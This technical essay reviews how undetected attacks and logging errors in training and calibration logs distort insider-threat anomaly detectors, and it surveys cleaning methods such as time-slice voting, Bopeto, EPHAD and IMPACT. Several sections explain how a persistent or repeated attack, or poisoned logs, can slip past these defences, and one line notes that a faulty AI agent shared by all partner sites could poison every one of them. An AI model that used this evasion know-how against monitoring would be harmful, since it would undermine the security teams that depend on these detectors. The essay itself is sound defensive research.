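Suppose a team calibrates on one million events with a target false-positive rate of 0.01%. The threshold is then the 100th-highest score. If 50 of the events are undetected attacks that outscore everything else, only 50 of the top 100 are benign, so the true rate is about 0.005%. At ten million events a day, the team would get about 500 false alarms instead of 1,000. It would also miss attacks that score between the 50th- and 100th-highest benign scores, which a threshold set on clean logs would have caught.

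With 100 or more such attacks, the threshold lies among the attacks' scores. The next table shows what happens if future attacks have the same score distribution as those in the calibration data.

| Attacks among a million calibration events | Contamination | True false-positive rate | Similar attacks that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.01% | all |
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.005% | all |
| 90 | 0.009% | 0.001% | all |
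| 100 | 0.01% | at most about 0.0001% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.02% | at most about 0.0001% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | at most about 0.0001% | 10% |

Contamination of 0.005% matters here because it is half the target false-positive rate of 0.01%. If the target were 1%, the same 50 attacks would lower the true false-positive rate only to 0.995%. A team should therefore judge contamination relative to its target false-positive rate.

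The team may not notice the problem from the total number of alarms. If attacks continue at the same rate as in the calibration data, ten million events will include 500 attack events. These raise 500 alarms, which with the 500 false alarms add up to the 1,000 the team expected. The total falls only if the attacks have stopped, and the team may then take the drop as a sign that the detector is working well.

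Real attacks won't all outscore everything else. Bashari and colleagues prove a limit that allows for this. If the calibration data contain n₀ benign events and n₁ attacks, and F is the average share of those attacks that score no higher than the threshold, the true false-positive rate is at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1))·(1 − α − F).

Undetected attacks in the calibration data can remove many false alarms but can add hardly any. When all 50 attacks outscore the benign events, F is 0 and the limit is 0.005%, as in the example. If attacks score just like benign events, F is 1 − α and the limit is α. In the worst case for false alarms, every attack scores low, so F is 1 and the limit rises from 0.01% to 0.0100005%.

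The better a detector is at recognising attacks, therefore, the more its threshold can be raised by attacks in the calibration logs. Google logged very roughly 380 million events during the two-week exercise, including the volunteers' 980 attack events. If a team had calibrated Facade on those logs with a target false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 3,800 events would have been above the threshold. Only four of them were attacks, so the true false-positive rate would have been about 0.1% below the target. If all 980 had outscored everything else, it would have been about a quarter below. Poisoned training logs can also keep attacks from raising the threshold, but only by lowering the attacks' scores, which makes the detector miss them anyway.

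Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six image datasets, with the same contamination in the training and calibration data. The table gives the results for a target of 1%.

| Contamination | True false-positive rate | Extra anomalies caught with clean calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% |

At 5% contamination, cleaning only the calibration data would have nearly doubled the number of anomalies caught. With a target of 3% and the same contamination, it would have raised that number by only 45%, which fits the point that contamination should be compared with the target.

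Random logging errors can also raise the threshold. If a log attributes one event in a thousand to a random person, a million calibration events include about 1,000 random pairings of people and documents, and a good detector will give most of them high scores. The 100 events above the threshold may then all be logging errors. In that case, an attack would raise an alarm only if it scored higher than about 90% of the random pairings. A fixed audit budget doesn't solve this, because new logging errors would fill the analysts' list every day.

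### Normal behaviour missing from the calibration data

Calibration data can also lack some kinds of normal activity, which raises false alarms. Suppose a company calibrates its detector in the spring, but its annual audit is in January. During the audit, accountants open files all over the company, generating 0.1% of all events. If a tenth of these events score above the threshold, they add 0.01 percentage points to the false-positive rate. With a target rate of 0.01% and ten million events a day, false alarms double from 1,000 to 2,000 a day.

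If a share m of benign activity is of a kind missing from the calibration data, and a share q of that activity scores above the threshold, the false-positive rate is about (1 − m)·α + m·q. Even a small m matters when α is tiny.

Calibrating the threshold on the detector's own training events can have a similar effect. The detector may have learned to give those events low scores, so the threshold is too low for new events.

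Removing attacks too aggressively can also remove normal behaviour. In the image tests, Bashari and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring calibration images, removing as many images as there were anomalies. Many of the deleted images were normal, and the false-positive rate rose to 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6% at the three levels of contamination, against a target of 1%.

When the calibration set is missing some normal behaviour, analysts get too many alarms, so the team usually notices quickly. Undetected attacks in the set reduce the number of alarms and attract less attention. If both problems occur together, their effects can cancel out, so a detector can produce the expected number of false alarms even when its calibration set is badly contaminated.

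### Undiscovered attacks in the test data

Researchers usually count any alarm on an event labelled benign as a false positive, even if the event is really an attack that nobody has discovered. Kantchelian and colleagues counted every event except the volunteers' 980 as a non-attack. Some of those other events may have been malicious, since Facade had found unsuspected attacks at Google soon after its launch.

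Let u be the share of supposedly benign test events that are really attacks, r the share of those that raise an alarm, and f the true false-positive rate. The measured rate is then

(1 − u)·f + u·r.

If u is one in a million and r is one half, this raises a true rate of one in 100,000 by about 5% and a true rate of one in a million by about 50%. Wrong labels do more damage at lower false-positive rates, as does contaminated calibration data.

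Undiscovered attacks labelled benign in the test data can also make the better of two detectors look worse. Suppose a test has a million events labelled benign, of which 20 are undiscovered attacks. One detector raises ten false alarms and finds none of the 20 attacks. The other raises five false alarms and finds 15 of them. By the test's labels, the first detector has ten false positives and the second has 20, because the 15 attacks it found count as false positives.

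Measured recall can also be wrong, because the total number of attacks in the test leaves out undiscovered ones. These are probably harder to detect than known attacks, so measured recall is likely to be too high.

Widely used benchmarks also contain labelling errors. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes flaws in the labels of a popular network-traffic dataset and notes that researchers rarely check such labels. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version and also removes duplicates and connections with conflicting labels. But its test set has only 40,000 benign connections, so one wrong label can still change the measured false-positive rate by 0.0025 percentage points, two and a half times a target rate of one in 100,000.

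Checking the alarms is a remedy that takes fairly little work. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a million benign test events produce only about ten alarms, and analysts could investigate all of them before calculating the rate. This still relies on the analysts recognising any attacks among them.

### Estimating the contaminated share

The most direct way to estimate contamination is to check a random sample of events. If analysts check 300,000 events and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 events is an attack. At five minutes per event, checking that many would take 25,000 hours.

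Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, avoid labels altogether. Their method has three steps:

1. Ten different detectors score every event, which turns each event into a point with ten coordinates.
2. A statistical model groups the points into clusters, and the method ranks the clusters from most to least anomalous.
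3. The method estimates how likely it is that only the top cluster is anomalous, that the top two are, and so on. It combines these probabilities with the sizes of the clusters to get a range of plausible values for the contaminated share.

The user has to estimate how likely the data are to contain no anomalies, and how likely they are to contain more than, say, 15%. The method assumes that anomalies never make up more than 25% of the data. On 22 datasets, its average error was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 alternatives.

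That is useful if the true share is around 10%. In a log where attacks make up one event in 100,000, an error of 2.6 percentage points would be 2,600 times the true share. The method might well make smaller errors on cleaner data, but it would need ten attacks in a million events to form a distinct cluster, and attacks by different people may have little in common.

If a company has thoroughly investigated one office's logs, it could try to use the result to estimate contamination at another office. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis developed a method for this kind of problem in *Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity*. It assumes that the scores of normal events have similarly shaped distributions in both places. It chooses the cutoff at the second office so that the scores below it best match the normal scores at the first, and treats everything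 above the cutoff as contamination.

Across 206 pairs of datasets, estimates of the second dataset's contamination were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Assuming that it had the same contamination as the first gave an error of 7.5 points. The tests included traffic from internet-connected devices infected by botnets, with a true contamination rate of 1%, which is a thousand times higher than one in 100,000.

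A rough estimate of the contaminated share may be good enough for training. Some detectors use this estimate to set how much of their training data to treat as suspect. *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues, 2024) tested such detectors with wrong estimates on six benchmarks and found that the errors did no harm and sometimes helped. But many teams also use the estimate to set the threshold, so that the detector flags the share of events they believe to be anomalous. A team that estimated one in 10,000 when the true share was one in 100,000 would get ten times as many alarms as it would with the correct figure.

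A team can find out how far a calibrated threshold is off by counting the attacks among the events above it, without knowing the total contamination. In the example with a million calibration events, only 100 events are above the threshold and need checking.

### Studies with 5% contamination

Most published tests use data that is far more contaminated than a company's access log is likely to be. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) reports that researchers typically test contamination between 0% and 20%. In 57 image and text datasets from a well-known benchmark collection, the median share of anomalies was 5%, which is 5,000 times a target of one in 100,000. Google's poisoning test used unusually low contamination, at most about 0.0025%.

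Many studies use measures that don't depend on the threshold, such as the area under the ROC curve. Others choose the threshold using labelled attacks. Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, picked the threshold with the best F1 on a fifth of the labelled test data and tested their network detectors on the rest. A company without labelled attacks couldn't do this. Both kinds of study measure how contamination damages a detector's scores, but not how it damages a threshold calibrated on contaminated data.

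*Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a recent paper by Donné, Davis and colleagues, reports on detectors trained to find failures in the air-pressure systems of trucks. Anomalies made up 1.67% of the original training data. The table shows how the area under the precision-recall curve changed as contamination rose above that level.

| Contamination | Autoencoder | One-class SVM | Isolation Forest |
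|---|---|---|---|
| 3.28% | −5.5% | −3.5% | +1.0% |
| 6.35% | −21.0% | −12.4% | −0.8% |
| 14.5% | −28.6% | −34.6% | −2.5% |
| 45.9% | −55.4% | −69.1% | −14.3% |

The one-class SVM, like the autoencoder, learns a model of what is normal, in its case by drawing a boundary around the normal data. Contamination degraded both methods much more than it degraded Isolation Forest.

These figures reflect both higher contamination and less normal training data, because Donné and colleagues raised the contamination by removing normal examples instead of adding anomalies. By my calculation, the detectors at 6.35% had lost about three-quarters of their normal training data, and those at 45.9% had lost about 98%. Some of the decline probably comes from having too little normal data. The study also has no clean baseline. The researchers say they left out levels such as 0.1% because reaching them would have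 meant discarding anomalies or changing the dataset.

Isolation Forest was less robust in their other test of rising contamination, which used data from server machines. Its score fell by 32.8% as contamination rose from 4.5% to 28.4%, while the autoencoder's fell by 26.9%. A security team therefore shouldn't choose a detector just because it resisted contamination on somebody else's data.

On the server data, contamination tended to do more additional harm when the anomalies were spread out than when they were close together, although the correlation was only 0.40. This does not necessarily contradict the argument that many copies of the same attack are especially harmful. All the anomalies were already in the training data at the lowest contamination level, so tightly clustered ones may have done most of their damage before the comparison began.

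The calibration results of Bashari and colleagues are easier to apply to security logs, because the effect depends on the ratio of contamination to the target false-positive rate. They tested contamination from one to five times their 1% target. For a target of one in 100,000, the same ratios correspond to 100 to 500 attack events in a log of ten million. If the same share of those attacks scored above the threshold as in the image tests, the true false-positive rate would fall to between 80% and 40% of the target. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because few attack events score in the top 1 in 100,000.

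## Cleaning the logs and training on dirty ones

Sanitisation means removing suspected contamination from the logs before training. In one test on web traffic, it raised a detector's recall from 0 to 100%, but on one of the servers it multiplied the false-positive rate by 34. Some other methods leave the logs unchanged and correct the detector's scores afterwards, while others keep the suspicious events but relabel them as anomalies. All of these methods rely on an estimate of which events are attacks, and most get that estimate from a model trained on the same dirty logs.

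### A vote among time slices

The method of Cretu and colleagues relies on timing. They expect any particular attack to occupy a short stretch of a long log, while ordinary activity recurs throughout. The method has four steps:

1. Cut the log into slices of 3 to 5 hours, and train a separate small model on each slice.
2. Have every small model label every item in the training data, with 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal.
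3. Average the labels to get a score for each item.
4. Remove the items that score above a threshold V, and train the final detector on the rest.

With N small models, the score of an item P is

score(P) = (w₁L₁ + … + w_N·L_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N),

where Lᵢ is the label from model i and wᵢ is that model's weight. The weights can all be equal, or each can be the number of items that the model trained on. Weighting by size worked slightly better.

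A small model whose slice contained the attack will probably call the attack normal. Let Np be the largest share of the models that any one attack has poisoned in this way. If all the other models recognise the attack as abnormal, its score is 1 − Np, and the vote removes it only if that is more than V. The condition for the method to work is therefore

1 − V > Np.

For example, training one small model on each three-hour slice of 300 hours of traffic gives 100 models. If V is 0.35, the vote removes any item that more than 35 models label abnormal. If an attack occurred in 10 slices, the other 90 models label it abnormal, so it scores 0.90 and is removed. If it occurred in 70 slices, only 30 models label it abnormal, so it stays in the training data.

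### Results on three servers

Cretu and colleagues tried this on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers (www1, www and lists). They used the first 300 hours for the small models, the next 100 for the cleaned training set and the last 100 for testing. The traffic contained real attacks on forum software, including 70 to 99 attack packets in each server's test data.

They cleaned the data for two detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both look at short sequences of bytes in each packet but learn in different ways.

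| Detector and server | Recall, uncleaned | Recall, cleaned | False-positive rate, uncleaned | False-positive rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

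When its training data was not cleaned, Anagram learned the attacks as normal and missed all of them. Removing known attacks from the data with signatures from Snort, a rule-based detector, raised its recall to only 17–21%.

The gain in recall is large, but the alarms would still be hard to use. On www, Anagram trained on the cleaned data would raise about 2,200 false alarms and 70 real ones, a precision of about 3%. Most of Payl's false-positive rates are far higher.

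Cleaning lowered false alarms in only one case, Payl on the lists server, where Payl had flagged attack packets and benign packets equally often before cleaning. Payl builds a separate model for each packet length, and a bad model for packets of length 161 had caused many of the false alarms. The vote removed the packets that had produced that model.

These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Cretu and colleagues report results for the value of V that gave the best detection. They describe the tuning as automatic, but finding the best value requires knowing which test packets are attacks. Good values lay between 0.15 and 0.45 and were similar on all three servers, so a team might do reasonably well using one of these values.

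### An attack in every slice

Cretu and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails by putting a copy of one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final model. With V at 0.35, Anagram's recall fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. The false-positive rate stayed the same on two servers and fell slightly on the third, so monitoring false alarms would not have revealed the drop in recall.

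The attack survives because every small model has learned it as normal. Lowering V doesn't help, since the attack's score is 0.

An attack that keeps changing is easier to remove. In another test, each of the 100 slices contained 20 differently scrambled versions of the same kind of malicious code. All 100 small models still flagged new versions as abnormal, because on average 82% of the byte sequences in those new versions were unfamiliar.

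This protection would probably be weaker for a detector like Facade, which pools similar people and documents. If an engineer steals a different payroll table every week for a year, an equivalent of Anagram for access logs might classify the thefts as 52 unfamiliar events, but Facade would group them as 52 events of the same kind. Linwei Ding's uploads at Google went on for almost a year. If there were some every month, a vote among monthly models could easily have kept them in the training data.

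### Exchanging models between sites

To catch attacks that persist at one site, Cretu and colleagues suggest that each site train a second model on the items its vote removed and send this "abnormal model" to partner sites. A site whose model has learned an attack as normal can then find that attack in a partner's abnormal model. The sites don't exchange models of normal traffic, because normal traffic differs too much between them.

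They tested this by poisoning one server at a time with each of the four forum attacks, while assuming that the other two servers had filtered it out. Recall on the poisoned servers averaged between 45% and 52%. There were two ways to use the partners' models, and both brought it back to 100%:

- Deleting from the local model every byte sequence that also appears in a partner's abnormal model took less than half a minute. It roughly doubled or tripled the false-positive rate, to between 0.24% and 0.71%.
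- Rechecking the training packets against the partners' models, dropping those that matched and retraining took between 11 and 33 minutes. The false-positive rate stayed at or below its earlier level.

The first way raises more false alarms because some of what one site removes is ordinary traffic at another. A dishonest partner could exploit this by sending a model that marks another site's normal traffic as abnormal. Cretu and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

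The exchange also fails if the same attack has poisoned every partner site. The paper argues that an attacker would need a lot of resources and knowledge to poison them all at once. This argument is plausible for a human attacker, but less so for a faulty AI agent that all the partners use.

For access logs, the partners could be offices of one company. Separate companies may not want to take part, because a model of unusual accesses could reveal who works on what.

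### Cleaning from the first ten rounds of training

Many cleaning methods require knowing how much of the data is contaminated, which is hard to estimate for a log with very few attacks. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Bopeto that doesn't need this number. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct each example, but stops training after ten rounds.

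After each round, Bopeto measures how similar every example is to its reconstruction. It then takes the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from one round to the next. Suppose one example's similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Its changes are all 0.1, so their standard deviation is 0. Another example goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.55 and up to 0.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.17. Anomalies tend to have unusual standard deviations, because the half-trained network reconstructs them erratically. An Isolation Forest looks for outliers among the standard deviations, and Bopeto deletes every example it flags.

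Masakuna and colleagues tested Bopeto on ten datasets, including four of network attacks and one of credit card fraud. They trained several detectors on each dataset before and after cleaning it with Bopeto. Cleaning removed up to 100% of the contamination and kept at least 90% of the normal examples. The detectors' F1 improved by 11.2% on average and their accuracy by 7.3%. Bopeto had trouble when contamination exceeded about 23%, a level that access logs shouldn't reach.

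The bigger problem is that Bopeto removes some examples even from clean data, because the Isolation Forest always flags some as outliers. If it deleted 10% of a log with 10 billion events, of which 10,000 were malicious, it would remove about 100,000 legitimate events for every malicious event in the log. The actual share could be much smaller, but even 0.1% would be about 10 million legitimate events.

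The method also doesn't fully remove the need for a contamination share, because the Isolation Forest needs a cutoff and uses its own estimate when the user doesn't supply a share. Masakuna and colleagues think this cutoff may explain why the number of wrongly deleted examples doesn't follow the amount of contamination. They also used labelled test data to set the detectors' alarm thresholds, which a company without known attacks couldn't do.

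### Adding outside evidence to the scores

A company that buys a detector may be unable to retrain it or see what it trained on. Patra and Ben Taieb developed EPHAD for this situation. It leaves the detector as it is and changes each event's score with evidence from another source. If s(x) is the detector's score for how normal an event looks, and T(x) is how normal it looks according to the evidence, the new score is

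s(x) + T(x)/β.

A smaller β gives the evidence more weight relative to the detector. The default is 0.5. Suppose a detector trained on poisoned logs scores a theft 2.0 and a legitimate event 1.5, so the theft looks more normal. If the evidence is 0.1 for the theft and 0.9 for the legitimate event, the new scores at the default β are 2.2 and 3.3, and the theft now looks more suspicious.

In one test, the detector looked for faults in simulated thermal images of a solar power plant. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.949 after training on clean data and 0.905 with 10% contamination. Adding evidence from two simple rules, one about sudden changes between images and one about departures from the day's average temperature, raised the contaminated detector's area to 0.935, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The rules alone reached only 0.695. This is encouraging because many companies could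 write rules of similar quality for their own logs.

For photographs, the evidence came from CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, and the results depended heavily on how good CLIP was at the task. On RealIAD, a set of industrial images, CLIP alone reached an area of only 0.657, and adding it to one of the better detectors lowered that detector's area from 0.891 to 0.694. A version of EPHAD that sets β automatically did little better, at 0.728.

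Patra and Ben Taieb also derive when the adjustment brings the detector's picture of normal data closer to the truth. The average of T/β over truly normal events has to be greater than

log(average of e^(T/β)),

where this second average is over the contaminated distribution that the detector has learned.

The condition is much harder to meet when contamination is rare. Suppose the evidence is 0 for every attack and for 1% of normal events, and 1 for all other normal events. With β at 0.5, the left side is 1.98. The right side is about 1.90 at 10% contamination, so the evidence helps, but it is about 1.99 at one attack in a million, so the evidence does more harm than good. In a log with ten million events a day, it would make about 100,000 legitimate events look more suspicious to expose ten attacks. Outside evidence for access logs therefore needs a very low error rate on ordinary work,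 or a β large enough to limit its influence.

### Relabelling suspects as anomalies

Deleting a real attack from the logs wastes an example of what the detector should catch. *IMPACT* instead moves suspected attacks to the anomalous class. To find them, it trains a first model on everything and estimates how each training example affects the model's errors on a separate validation set. The estimate for an example z is

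I(z) = −Σ ∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where the sum is over the validation examples v. L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, averaged over the training data. If I(z) is positive, removing z should reduce the validation loss. *IMPACT* treats every such example as contamination and changes its label from normal to anomalous. Under a simplified form of the loss, relabelling an example reduces the estimated loss by twice as much as removing it.

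The paper tested the method on eight time-series datasets, such as server measurements and heart recordings, with 2% contamination. It also compared relabelling the suspects with dropping them or leaving them in as normal. Patra and Ben Taieb report a similar comparison on seven image datasets. One of their detectors repeatedly dropped suspects during training. Another used Latent Outlier Exposure, which relabels suspects fully or partly. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve.

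| Treatment of suspects | Time series, 2% contamination | Images, 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Left in as normal | 0.680 | 0.789 |
| Dropped | 0.710 | 0.818 |
| Relabelled fully | 0.719 | 0.808 |
| Relabelled partly | not tested | 0.847 |
| Random examples relabelled | 0.654 | not tested |

Dropping suspected anomalies helped in both studies. Fully relabelling them worked slightly better than dropping them for time series and slightly worse for images. Partial relabelling, which hedges against mistakes, did best. Relabelling examples at random was worse than leaving the contamination in, so the choice of suspects matters a lot. Almost half of the average gain from dropping suspects in the time series came from one dataset of brain recordings, so the typical gain was smaller than the average suggests.

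*IMPACT* also had ten labelled anomalies of each known type, so relabelling a few hundred suspects as anomalies could give it many more real ones. Relabelling suspects would help Facade barely more than dropping them unless the team gave the real attacks extra weight, because its synthetic positives would far outnumber a few hundred real attacks.

### Rare work that looks like an attack

The *IMPACT* paper acknowledges that its method may mistake rare normal groups for anomalies. Every method here that deletes or relabels events has the same problem, because these methods can't distinguish rare normal work from rare attacks.

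This is easiest to see in the vote among time slices. Suppose a company cuts a year of access logs into 2,920 three-hour slices, and a payroll run that takes one working day a month appears in about 36 of them. If each small model treats only the activity in its own slice as normal, 99% of the models will flag the payroll run as abnormal, and the vote will remove it. A theft that happened in 36 slices would get the same score, so no value of V could remove the theft and keep the payroll run.

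Longer slices help with the payroll run, which appears in all 12 months, but an annual audit would still appear in only one or two. Longer slices also make it easier for a persistent thief to appear in most of them.

Cretu and colleagues found that when a single three-hour model did all the voting, it removed so much normal traffic that Anagram's final false-positive rate was 99%. With all 100 models voting, the rate was 0.09%. The vote removes less ordinary activity when the models cover more varied periods.

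Legitimate work can cause false alarms when it is missing from the training data, just as it can when missing from the calibration data. The risk is greater for a classifier trained on synthetic positives, because the only examples it has that resemble the work removed by cleaning are labelled anomalous. Many other detectors have no examples like the removed work and may judge it by similar events that remain.

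For example, suppose lawyers collecting evidence open engineering files 10,000 times a year, when chance would predict a million. The lift is 0.01, which is low but far above the level that should raise an alarm in a log with 10 billion events. If cleaning removes those 10,000 events, about ten million synthetic positives of lawyers opening engineering files remain, with no natural events to offset them. The detector would then rank the lawyers' work, about 27 events a day, among the most suspicious activity in the company. A team could also leave out the matching synthetic positives, but none of these papers tests that.

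Few of the tests used synthetic positives. Neither Cretu and colleagues nor Masakuna and colleagues used them. *IMPACT* makes its own by slightly changing the internal features of normal examples, and it outperformed the detectors it was compared with. One of the image detectors that Patra and Ben Taieb adjusted, DRÆM, trains on photographs with artificial defects. EPHAD improved it on all eight image datasets, and the combination also beat CLIP alone on five of them. These results suggest that cleaning and score adjustment can work with synthetic positives, but none of the tests used swapped pairs or access logs.

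Looser cleaning leaves more attacks in the training data, but it may often be the better choice for a log like Google's. Facade still found some of the volunteers' attack after four copies of every event in it had entered the training data. Removing a handful of old thefts would therefore improve detection little, while removing the lawyers' work would cause false alarms every day. Noise-tolerant loss functions and estimators that resist extreme values are alternatives that don't delete any data. Cleaning should be most useful against large bursts of repeated bad activity, which are also the easiest for a vote among slices to find.

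### Cleaning logs with a model trained on them

Using a detector to clean its own training data is somewhat circular, because the detector removes only the thefts it can already recognise. If contaminated logs have led it to treat a certain theft as normal, that theft stays in the data.

The objection is almost exactly right for an ideal classifier that ranks events by lift. Suppose the team deletes every kind of event with a lift below some threshold t, retrains the classifier and raises alarms below the same threshold. The deleted kinds now have a lift of zero, so they still raise alarms. If the team deleted only a small share of the log, the other kinds keep nearly the same lift as before, so they still don't raise alarms.

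Real models are not ideal, and cleaning their own training data can improve them. In the image tests above, the detector that dropped examples it flagged as suspicious during training improved on six of seven datasets. But 10% of its training data was contaminated, and it had to be given that share in advance. When only one event in a million is an attack, cleaning can help much less, and there are far more legitimate events it could remove by mistake.

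Voting by slices partly avoids the circularity because it uses the timing of events, which a single model does not use. In the earlier example of engineers and payroll tables, chance predicted a million visits a year, and 100 legitimate visits plus 10,000 thefts gave a lift of about 0.01. If all the thefts happened in one week, a model trained on that week would give a lift of about 0.5, but models trained on the other 51 weeks would give about 0.0001. The vote would then remove the thefts, along with the 100 legitimate visits. If the thefts were spread evenly over the year, every weekly model would give the same 0.01 as the yearly one, and slicing would not help.

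Outside evidence also avoids this circularity, provided it doesn't come from the same logs. The rules for the solar plant came from knowledge of how such plants work, and CLIP had learned from other images. An access log could be compared with records of which employees were on call or had been assigned to a project. Some of EPHAD's other tests used less independent evidence, from a second detector that looked for outliers in the test data. Such a detector can avoid errors caused by contaminated training data, but it may treat an attack as normal if the test data contain many copies of it.

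*IMPACT* is somewhat circular because its validation set is a random 20% of the training data, which should contain about the same share of unlabelled attacks as the rest. If one kind of theft is common in both parts, training on it as normal will reduce the validation loss for the same kind of theft, and the method may treat the contamination as helpful.

A small set of events that analysts have checked would be a better validation set. Analysts could also check the suspects before anyone deletes them, which would protect rare but legitimate work. Checking 1,000 suspects at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, which is reasonable for a model that may stay in use for a year. Cretu and colleagues propose an automated version for web traffic. When two models disagree about a packet, the system sends it to a heavily monitored copy of the server to see whether it causes an attack.

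Access logs have no such test, because opening a stolen document does nothing unusual to the server. Analysts would have to ask why the person needed the document, and checking only flagged events would miss any theft that every model scores as normal. A team could spend part of its time on events where the slice models or outside evidence contradict the main model, since the main model is most likely to have learned an attack as normal there.
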